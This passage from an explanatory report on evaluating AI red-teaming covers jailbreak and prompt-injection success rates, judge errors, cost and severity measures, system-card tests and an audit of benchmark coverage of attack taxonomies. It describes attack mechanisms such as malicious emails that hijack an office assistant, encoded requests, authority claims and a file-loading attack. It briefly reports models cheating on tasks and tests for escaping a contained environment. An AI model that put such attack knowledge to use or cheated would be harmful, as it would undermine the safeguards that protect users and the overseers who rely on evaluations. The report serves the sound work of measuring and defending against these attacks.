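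Adapted attacks make models harder to compare. If a tester spends two days on one model and then finds a weakness in another within an hour, the difference may come from the models, the tester's luck or what the tester learned from the first model. Using the same attacker and the same number of attempts on every model removes only part of the problem, because an automated attacker's methods may happen to suit one model better than another.

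### The search for new categories

Rehberger's attack could also count as a new category. He set up a website and some files so that the agent, while trying to complete an ordinary request, took a series of reasonable-looking steps and ended up running his code. Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as a case where the model treats data as an instruction, but the data here contained no harmful instruction. A catalogue that lists only ways of planting instructions would have no entry for this attack. A specialist in ordinary computer security would find the last step familiar, since getting a program to load the wrong file is an old technique.

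This is a good reason to bring in people from outside the core team. In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, which *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks and improve testing. Regional experts could help with languages that have little training text, where Microsoft's own team could not say whether a model's refusals would hold.

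Whether outside experts find new categories depends largely on what the organiser asks them to do. If Microsoft asked a regional expert to translate a stored set of attacks, it would be testing known attacks in another language. Asking the same expert how people in their region might abuse the model or be harmed by it could reveal something that no catalogue contains. The second request is riskier for the organiser, because the expert may spend weeks on it and find nothing that a developer can fix.

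Testers with an open brief can also find a new harm category without finding a new attack category. In Microsoft's prototype of an automated scammer, the use of a persuasive model was unfamiliar, but nothing in the account suggests that the jailbreak behind it was unusual. Such a finding is valuable, but it would not add to a catalogue of attack mechanisms. Reports that count "novel findings" without separating harms from mechanisms can therefore make the search for new attacks look more productive than it was.

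Finding no new category is the hardest result to interpret. Five people with similar training could get this result after two days, and so could forty people from different fields after six months. The second search would be much better evidence that no new categories exist, but neither group could know how many it missed.

### How a discovery becomes a fixed test item

Attacks move between tiers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on the company's safety tests, depends on moving attacks from contests into benchmarks. By early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports.

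The process starts with public contests in which people attack models whose names Gray Swan hides. The company has held 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. The November 2026 contest lasted twelve days and involved 24 models. Gray Swan has had official help with some contests, such as one on indirect prompt injection that it designed with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its researchers write benchmarks with attacks from the contests, run the benchmarks on new models and publish the results, but keep the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

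Suppose a contestant discovers that the office assistant follows instructions given through some feature of an email's layout that no catalogue mentions. At first, the attack belongs to a new category. Other contestants hear about it and adjust the layout until it works on other models, which makes their versions adapted attacks. Gray Swan then stores one version as a benchmark item. For every model it tests afterwards, the item is a known attack, even though the public has never seen it.

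Storing the attack makes scores comparable, but the attack was dangerous in the contest because people could change it, and the stored item stays the same. A later model may resist the stored layout but fail against a slightly different one. The selection also favours attacks that worked on the models in the contest, so an attack that failed against all of them has little chance of becoming an item, even if it would work on next year's model.

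MLCommons can't stop a company from training on the prompts in its public benchmark, whereas Gray Swan can at least make this difficult by keeping its items private. But outsiders who can't see the items can't count how many attack categories they cover or check whether fifty items are the same attack reworded. Publishing a breakdown by attack category, without the attack text, would give outsiders much of what they need and reveal little to attackers.

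Stored items also need maintenance. According to *Gray Swan*, the company and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark while testing Mythos Preview. The tracker's changelog for 2 December 2026 refers to version 2.0 of its indirect prompt injection benchmark. New items can make a test difficult again after developers have fixed the old weaknesses, but the new scores can't be compared with older ones unless somebody also runs the new version on the older models.

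Attacks can also move back from the known tier to the adapted tier, when a tester rewrites a stored item until it beats a new model. This is probably the most efficient way to use a fixed set, because the items that a model only narrowly resists show where a little more effort might succeed.

### Reading the November 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model and the tests it went through. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, each with a system card. To place a result from either card in a tier, a reader needs to know whether the testers could change an attack after seeing the model's reply, and whether they could test categories outside their original list.

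The cards are organised by harm, setting and safeguard rather than by how new the attacks are. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on capabilities, safeguards and threat modelling. The part on safeguards covers jailbreak robustness in two separate places, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The Fable 5.2 card lists prompt injection under agent safety, according to the section list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table assigns the adversarial tests in the two cards to tiers as far as their labels allow, and adds results from two outside organisations that tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

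| Model | Test | Tier | What the assignment depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak robustness, in OpenAI's card | Known, adapted or both | Whether the attacker could revise a failed attack |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests about evading biological screening, by SecureBio | Known | Nothing further: SecureBio used a benchmark |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, by Gray Swan (1.4% and 2.9% success per attempt) | Known for single messages | Whether longer conversations follow a stored script |
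| GPT-6.2 Astra | Cheating on ordinary tasks, by Gray Swan (0.8% of runs) | None | There is no attacker |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Prompt injection against agents, in Anthropic's card | Probably known and adapted | Which figures come from a fixed set and which from an adaptive attacker |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | UK AI Security Institute testing, in Anthropic's card | Probably none | Whether it tested the model's own conduct or an outsider's attacks |

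Earlier cards help with the uncertain rows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, separates static jailbreak evaluations from multi-turn ones. The static tests are known attacks by definition. "Multi-turn" means only that the conversation has several messages. Testers who send the same five messages to every model are replaying a known attack, while testers who choose the second message after reading the first reply are adapting it. The card also has a section on prompt injection, a term that describes how an attack reaches the model, whether or not the attack is new.

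Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview included both the fixed Agent Red Teaming benchmark and the adaptive Shade, which is the best clue to how it tested Fable 5.2. If the company used the same pair again, the two sets of figures belong in different tiers, and a reader should not average them. The UK AI Security Institute's testing is in the card's alignment section, near tests of whether the model tries to escape from a closed environment. It therefore probably concerns what the model does of its own accord, which can matter a great deal for safety but doesn't measure resistance to attack.

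A reader also has to check which version of a system a figure describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A reader could therefore learn little from a successful biology jailbreak against Mythos about whether Fable's safeguards would have stopped it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in the finished product. Such tests show how well the model itself resists attacks, but they may overstate an attacker's chance of success against the product.

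Some of Anthropic's findings don't fit neatly into any tier. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and the Opus 5.5 card reported the same for that model. The wording doesn't specify how a jailbreak would work, so the finding could cover a search for new categories as well as tests with older attacks. The strength of this evidence depends on who looked, for how long, and what Anthropic counts as critical. Anthropic did not treat the result as sufficient. It kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters while it worked on making them more robust, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

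The most detailed account of a single failure is in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), rather than in the cards. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological catastrophes, had access to several versions of the model: one with full production safeguards, one without the separate filters that block biological content, and one with no biological safeguards. It received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

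Without the separate filters, an early version rarely refused requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading screening. Earlier models tested the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, had done better. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark. The versions with production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with only the public product would not have found the problem. Testing without the filters showed SecureBio that they accounted for nearly all the refusals, and that the early version would rarely have refused anyone who got past them.

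SecureBio found this fault with a benchmark, the least novel kind of test, because it had unusually good access. OpenAI's repair is harder to judge from the same evidence. The updated version refused every request on the task that had exposed the fault, but a model can learn to refuse one set of requests without learning to refuse similar ones. Testers could check whether this happened by rewording the requests.

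## How results are measured: success rates, effort and severity

If an AI office assistant forwards meeting notes in response to 12 of 100 malicious emails, the attack success rate, or share of attacks judged to have worked, is 12%. That rate depends not only on the assistant but also on which emails the testers sent, how many tries they allowed and who decided what counted as success. Some teams instead report how much money or expert time they needed to find a reliable attack, and others grade how much damage an attack could do.

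### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare red teaming to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors care because they expect a similar difference among future patients. Likewise, a red-teaming success rate estimates the probability that an attack of a certain kind will succeed.

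Three things determine that probability. The success criterion is the rule for which replies count as harmful. The distribution of goals describes which forbidden requests attackers make and how often they make each. The conditions are the attacker's access, resources and information. Chouldechova and colleagues call these three a probabilistic threat model.

Evaluators can't observe the criterion or the distribution directly, so they use substitutes. A judge, either a person or a program, stands in for the criterion, and a finite set of requests stands in for the distribution. For a model *L*, requests *P*₁ to *P*ₙ and a judge *J* that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the simplest success rate is

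ASR = (1/*n*) × [*J*(*L*(*P*₁)) + … + *J*(*L*(*P*ₙ))]

An evaluator who collects more than one reply per request needs a rule for combining the results. Most studies count a request as a success if any attempt at it works, so their "attack" success rate is the share of requests that succeeded at least once. A team that sent 50 versions of each of 100 requests, and got at least one harmful reply to 80 of the requests, would report 80% even if 4,900 of its 5,000 messages had failed.

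Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each rate measures the quantity it is meant to estimate.

In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with 31% for an older method. But the new method generated 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one, while the older method got a single reply. If each reply had just a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply about 98% of the time. These success rates therefore can't show which method is better.

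The success rates in a study by Chu and colleagues were not a valid measure of policy violations. They wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, but many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Partly for this reason, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. The study also reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found one whose answer would clearly break the policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed, so a model could have scored badly without clearly breaking the policy more than once.

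### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. CAISI used 25 attempts in its tests of agent hijacking. If every goal had a 5% chance of success per attempt, 25 attempts at each would achieve about 72% of the goals.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance per try of achieving each goal in one half of a set, and no chance for the other half. The average success rate for a single try is 5%. With 25 tries per goal, the attacker would achieve about 93% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or about 46% overall.

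| Tries per goal | Every goal falls at 5% | Half fall at 10%, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Testers can't distinguish these two models by their average success rate on a single try, although an attacker who can keep trying would find one far more useful than the other. To see the difference, testers need to try each goal several times and publish how the successes are spread across goals.

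Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated part of Huang's experiment on two Llama 2 models. They varied the settings that control how random a model's replies are, and drew 49 replies per request at each setting. The average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. But more randomness made some requests work less often, while others that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, so the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose. Drawing many replies and counting the best accounted for most of the increase that Huang and colleagues had attributed to certain settings making the models more vulnerable.

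Repeating a plain request also gives a baseline for judging elaborate jailbreaks. If a new method doesn't clearly beat that baseline, there is little evidence that it helps. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues had tested on this model scored 88% with about as many tries, and most scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges.

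Gray Swan avoids some of this confusion by publishing the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its figures for chemical weapons requests were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every request were equally hard, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed about 30% of the time against Astra and 77% against Neon. If the successes came from a few weak spots, both 25-attempt rates would be lower. Real attempts also aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures, which raises their chances, and developers can ban an account that keeps trying.

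### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss a real success or count a harmless reply as one. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the evaluator should expect to see is

expected ASR = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the expected measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the expected measured rate is 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in errors.

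The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues used two judges to score their jailbreak on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate was 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet with a simple rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge built on ChatGPT. Using either judge alone would have made the results look consistent without showing which model was safer.

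Evaluators should measure how often an automated judge is wrong. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for FAR.AI's leaderboard in *AI Security Leaderboard* by labelling 600 replies by hand. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At those error rates, a true success rate of 80% would appear as about 62%. False alarms matter more when few attacks succeed. True rates of 1% and 2% would appear as 3.0% and 3.8%, making it hard to tell that one model is twice as easy to attack as the other. The best current models often score in this range, so evaluators should check their false alarms especially carefully.

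An evaluator who knows both of a judge's error rates can calculate the true success rate, but one pair of error rates may not fit every part of a test. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of real successes in biology and 11% in cybersecurity, so uncorrected results would make the biological safeguards look better than they were relative to the cybersecurity ones. Human labels are imperfect too. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were red teamers, not scientists, so they checked whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess rather than whether it would work.

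### The mix of attack categories

Even with a perfect judge, evaluators must decide how to weight the attack categories. Suppose they test two models in the office assistant with harmful requests in encoded text and with emails that claim a manager's authority. Attacks in each category succeed at a fixed rate against each model, and only the mix of categories changes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
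| Encoded requests | 2% | 20% |
| Authority claims | 30% | 10% |
| Overall, with 80 encoded requests and 20 authority claims | 7.6% | 18% |
| Overall, with 20 encoded requests and 80 authority claims | 24.4% | 12% |

Model A looks more than twice as safe in one test and half as safe in the other. The ranking changes when encoded requests make up about 53% of the test. Neither evaluator made an error, and running more attacks in the same proportions would only make each result more precise. An evaluator could justify a mix by showing that real attackers use it, but attackers would presumably change their methods once they knew a model's weakness. An attacker who always picks the most effective category would succeed 30% of the time against Model A and 20% of the time against Model B.

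Such choices affect any combined score, including the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which merges five evaluations. Measuring how varied the attacks are can help evaluators notice a lopsided test.

An earlier version of MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark introduced the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety performance with and without jailbreaks. Subtracting the ordinary failures helps avoid counting requests that models answer without a jailbreak, as many did in Chu's study, as jailbreak successes. The 2026 results amount to a gap of about 7.6 percentage points, but this is an average over the chosen attacks.

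A success rate gives no information about categories the evaluator left out. Suppose 7.6% of the tested attacks succeeded against Model A, but an untested category makes up 10% of the attacks it will face. Its overall rate could be anywhere from 6.8%, if the untested attacks never work, to 16.8%, if they always do. If attackers used only the untested category, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

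### Money and expert time

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by how much an attacker would need to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. Timm and colleagues broke down jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings, encodings and false claims of authority. These can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red teamer put together.

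The targets were 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. To save money, the team first ran every combination on a few requests, then ran the full set only with the combinations that did well. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The results below are from July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
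|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large for judge error to explain. The judge's misses probably made the weaker pair look better than it was. At average error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the team may have rejected many jailbreaks whose true success rate met its threshold.

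*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, explains that the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they measure how hard an attack is to find rather than its market price. The announcement also describes the $58 jailbreak of Grok as working in every domain. This seems to be a mistake, because one domain is enough under the technical report's definition, and the jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one.

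The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak, if one exists. Finding no successes among 1,000 random combinations suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations work. With over 100 million combinations, 300,000 jailbreaks could still work. An attacker with a good idea of where to look might find one in far fewer attempts than a random search would take.

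Expert guidance made a large difference on the weaker models. For Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. However, the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks. Across the ten pairings of a weaker model with a domain, the average success rates of the expert and random attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is unsurprising, because the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks and spread the combinations evenly over 23 core strategies.

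The leaderboard therefore gives little information about attacks that work in other ways. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that revise an attack after seeing the target's replies, because these cost too much to run on such a scale. They reworked published tricks, since developers often block the exact wording of well-known prompts, but they didn't tailor the new versions to any one model.

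The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports effort in hours of expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get the systems to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

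The experts could develop their own attacks, so this result is some evidence about attacks outside existing catalogues. The known attacks they tried on the later system had presumably failed, and a specialist could develop at least one unpublished attack in about a day. Finding nothing in seven hours would have been some evidence that new attacks were hard to find, but weak evidence that none existed, since AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

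The factor of 40 is less reliable than the direction of the change because it is based on one search for each system. If an expert had the same chance of success in every hour, a single success after seven hours would be compatible with an average search time of anywhere from about two hours to more than 250. Search time also depends on skill, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Effort figures can also become outdated quickly, because if somebody published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes.

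The figures also depend on the harm category and the attacker's access. AISI often found jailbreaks much faster for requests outside biological misuse, even on the same model, because some defences cover only one kind of request. Jailbreaking open-weight models took very little time because an attacker can easily remove their trained refusals. A developer could therefore quote an impressive number of hours that applies to only one harm category and one way of using the model.

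### Severity

Success rates and measures of effort do not show how much an attacker gains. AISI cautions that a model may comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use. Severity scales are meant to account for such differences.

After restoring access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with industry partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

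- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Graders may raise the provisional level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they may not lower it. Being able to raise the level helps because a powerful, hard-to-find jailbreak could get the same total as a famous one that adds little capability.

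The scale accounts for effort on its discoverability axis. A public technique gets the full score, and one that requires months of specialist work gets zero. Even AISI's seven-hour jailbreak would probably count as fairly discoverable.

The severity of a jailbreak can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been severe at the time, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak adds nothing and scores zero. Graders therefore have to date their severity grades and know what other tools can do.

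The Frontier Model Forum proposed a shared rating system in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it resembles CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws, and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. A common scale could help outside researchers, who depend on each developer's judgment. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A shared scale would clarify what is in dispute, but people could still disagree about how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

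Graders can rate the severity only of jailbreaks someone has found, so the grades contain no information about untested categories. Anthropic reported no evidence of critical-severity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If it was using its draft scale, that statement would not rule out jailbreaks at the next level down, CJS-3 (high).

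## Audits of how much of the published attack catalogue is tested

Researchers have published thousands of attacks, so an auditor can check how many the public benchmarks test. Iyer and colleagues, at the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this in May 2026. They collected attacks from 932 papers, sorted them into a grid of 24 cells and placed six benchmarks on the grid. The three main benchmarks covered at most six cells, or 25%. The same data can also give figures of about 80% and about 5%, depending on what the auditor counts.

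### From 932 papers to 24 cells

The papers came from a database kept by promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models. Iyer and colleagues kept only attacks on models in use, which excludes tampering with training data. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every named attack in each paper and record whether the paper presented it as new. This produced 6,366 mentions. A program matched the names to a taxonomy, first exactly and then by similar spelling, and Gemini classified the rest by mechanism. Merging repeated mentions left 2,521 attack groups. The team dropped 161 of these after reviewing them by hand, mostly because they were too vague, were not attacks or fell outside the audit's scope.

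The taxonomy has 507 leaves, each a narrow type of attack. The papers contained examples of 401, and the other 106 came from threat modelling. Every leaf belongs to one cell of the grid. The four rows show the attacker's goal: bypassing safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information, or disrupting the service. The six columns show which defence the attack gets past. For example, a model that could decode any disguise would stop every attack in the obfuscation column, and one that could always tell outside data from its user's instructions would stop every attack in the indirect injection column. All four malicious emails in the office assistant example therefore go in the indirect injection column, whether they imitate a system notice or claim a manager's authority.

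To check Gemini's work, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks. Gemini had listed 76 of them, and the nine it missed were all lesser-known. Two experts reviewed 200 of its classifications and judged 92% correct, but this figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. When two experts separately reviewed 115 cases, one accepted 92% of Gemini's choices and the other 72%. The stricter expert usually objected because they wanted a more specific leaf. The two agreed on the leaf in 70% of cases and on the cell in 86%, so results about cells are more reliable than results about leaves. The team placed the benchmarks itself by reading their documentation, so those placements don't depend on Gemini.

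### What the benchmarks cover

Of the three main benchmarks, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) runs 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, using 510 forbidden behaviours. The other two test agents. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 629 cases in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking applications.

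The table shows where Iyer and colleagues placed them. "Partial" means the benchmark has only one to four methods in the cell and doesn't focus on them. An asterisk marks a cell with no leaves.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal (images, audio) | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | HarmBench (partial) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partial) | None* | None |
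| System and tool hijacking | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None* |
| Information extraction | None | None | None | None* | InjecAgent, AgentDojo* | None |
| Service disruption | None | None | None | None* | None | None |

HarmBench has no cells in common with the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Those two cover exactly the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as having none in common. The other three benchmarks in the audit, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, only test safety bypass through obfuscation or persuasion, so they cover no cells beyond HarmBench's four.

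The cell for extracting information by indirect injection looks contradictory, because both agent benchmarks get credit for covering it, yet it has no leaves. The team probably used different rules to classify benchmarks and leaves. Suppose an email makes the office assistant forward the meeting notes to an outsider. The team classified the agent benchmarks by the attacker's goal, which would make this information extraction. But one of its rules for leaves counts an attack as hijacking if it works by making the model take an action, such as sending an email. Iyer and colleagues attribute the empty cell to a gap in their collection of papers. That seems less likely, since stealing data through injected instructions is a well-known attack and makes up 32 of InjecAgent's 62 goals.

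The mismatch hardly affects the result. Counting both agent benchmarks only as hijacking would put coverage at five of 24 cells, or 21%. Also excluding the five cells that have no leaves would put it at five of 19, or 26%. Dropping HarmBench's two partial cells has a larger effect, reducing coverage from the original six cells to four of 24, or 17%.

### Three ways to count coverage

| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Coverage |
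|---|---|---|
| Cells with at least one benchmark | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Leaves in those cells | 409 of 507 | About 80% |
| Attack methods run, for HarmBench's four cells | 18 of 364 leaves | About 5% |

Counting cells shows whether the benchmarks ignore whole kinds of attack, which helps someone decide which benchmark to build next. But one method can be enough to fill a cell. HarmBench gets partial credit in the cross-modal category for two methods that both use images, although the taxonomy's 48 leaves for multimodal jailbreaks also include audio and video.

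Counting the leaves in covered cells gives a much higher figure because the benchmarks test the areas that researchers study most. Safety bypass alone accounts for 74% of all leaves. Iyer and colleagues reject counting leaves this way because it treats the amount of research on a threat as a measure of its importance. It also credits a benchmark with every leaf in a cell, including leaves the benchmark never tests.

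The third figure is rough because it compares the number of methods with the number of leaves, as if each method tested exactly one leaf. HarmBench's 18 methods include three versions of one automated search and two of another, and counting each group once would leave 15 methods, or about 4%. But one method is a collection of jailbreaks written by people, which could belong to several leaves. The leaves are also uneven, since some describe ways of finding attacks rather than attacks, and 60 leaves each contain ten or more distinct techniques.

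Even so, the third figure is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know how many known attacks a model has faced. A model could resist all 18 methods and still fail against most of the other techniques in the same four cells. The cell count would not reveal this, and the leaf count would give the false impression that those techniques had been tested.

The agent benchmarks also contain many cases but few techniques. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases use either the malicious instruction alone or the same instruction preceded by one fixed sentence. AgentDojo's paper compares four wordings, one of which comes from InjecAgent. The four wordings would cover at most 9% of the hijacking cell's 45 leaves, and less if any share a leaf. Adding them to HarmBench's 18 methods would give 22 methods for the 507 leaves, or about 4%.

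AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The extra cases appear to come from new attacker goals in the office application, so they test more harms but no new ways to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add new attacks, and their documentation lists testing with the default attacks alone as an unsuitable use.

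### The missing row and column

Service disruption is the only target that, according to the audit, no benchmark tests. These attacks make a system slow, expensive or unreliable. Iyer and colleagues cite one that made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A judge that looks only for harmful content would miss it. Detecting it requires measuring tokens, time or cost, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found only 14 papers that reported an attack's token use or delay.

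AgentDojo partly covers this row, however. It records how often an agent still completes its user's task during an attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues treat as a measure of resistance to disruption. They also tried several injections meant only to make the agent stop work, and found them no more effective at this than their ordinary attack. Partial credit for that experiment would raise the total to seven cells, or 29%.

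AgentDojo's measure of disruption is flawed, though, because some of its attacks overwrite information that the user's task requires, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows. If the injected text replaces the details of a bill, the agent can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker, and the test counts this failure as disruption.

Some newer work tests attacks that cause disruption by driving up costs. *SHIELD* (2026) evaluates a defence against several published attacks that force models to produce very long outputs. *BenchOverflow* (2026) measures how far plain prompts can do the same. The audit cites it as a source of attacks but doesn't audit it as a benchmark. Neither *SHIELD* nor *BenchOverflow* seems to have become a standard. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (September 2026) still listed standardized benchmarks for resource exhaustion as future research.

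The model internals column is a different kind of gap, because most of its attacks read or change the values inside a model and so mainly concern open-weight models. On one set of harmful requests, an attack of this kind succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the automated search that benchmarks usually include. An evaluator of a hosted model could reasonably leave out most of this column, but not all of it, because one attack that makes a routing service send requests to a more expensive model worked on a commercial service.

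### New attacks and new names

In 18.4% of the 6,366 mentions, the paper presented the attack as its own invention, but the team fitted nearly all of these attacks into existing leaves of the taxonomy. Of the 161 groups it dropped, 41 had come with a claim of novelty, and the team concluded that none was a type of attack the taxonomy lacked. The audit therefore doesn't conflict with the finding by Damianakis and Psounis that their catalogue needed no seventh class.

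This is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because Iyer and colleagues built it from the same papers. An attack that worked in a new way could also have been placed in a broad leaf without anyone noticing that it was new. The leaf for altered images, for example, holds 126 attacks, and the team suggests splitting it into four because the techniques work differently.

The 18.4% also depends on how many old attacks each paper discusses. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with nine others contributes one new attack in ten mentions, however original that attack is. The rate fell from 27% in late 2023 to 15% in late 2024, then rose to 20% in early 2026. The number of new attacks claimed per paper has been steadier, at about 1.2 to 1.4 since early 2024. Researchers are claiming more new attacks mainly because they are writing more papers, and these counts show no sign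 that they are running out of ideas.

Duplicate names make it seem that there are more new attacks than there are. One automated search, for example, has 29 names across 376 papers. If three teams studied emails that claim a manager's authority and each named the technique differently, a survey of their titles would count three new attacks, although one defence might stop them all. In the audit's taxonomy, each leaf that contains any attack groups contains nearly six on average.

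Iyer and colleagues reviewed 76 doubtful claims of novelty and rejected 33. Fifteen of these were general labels rather than specific attacks, nine were duplicates from the same paper, five were rediscoveries that didn't credit the original, and four came from confusion over names. They also found 16 cases in which different methods shared a name, so counting names would have missed some real inventions.

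### Objections to the audit

Promptfoo sells testing tools and doesn't publish its rules for choosing papers. To see what the database might have missed, Iyer and colleagues checked the references in an independent survey of attacks on agents. Only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers were in their collection. They say the taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection had cited them. This makes it less likely that the taxonomy is missing a large category, but they checked only one survey, and the collection contains only English-language papers from a single preprint server.

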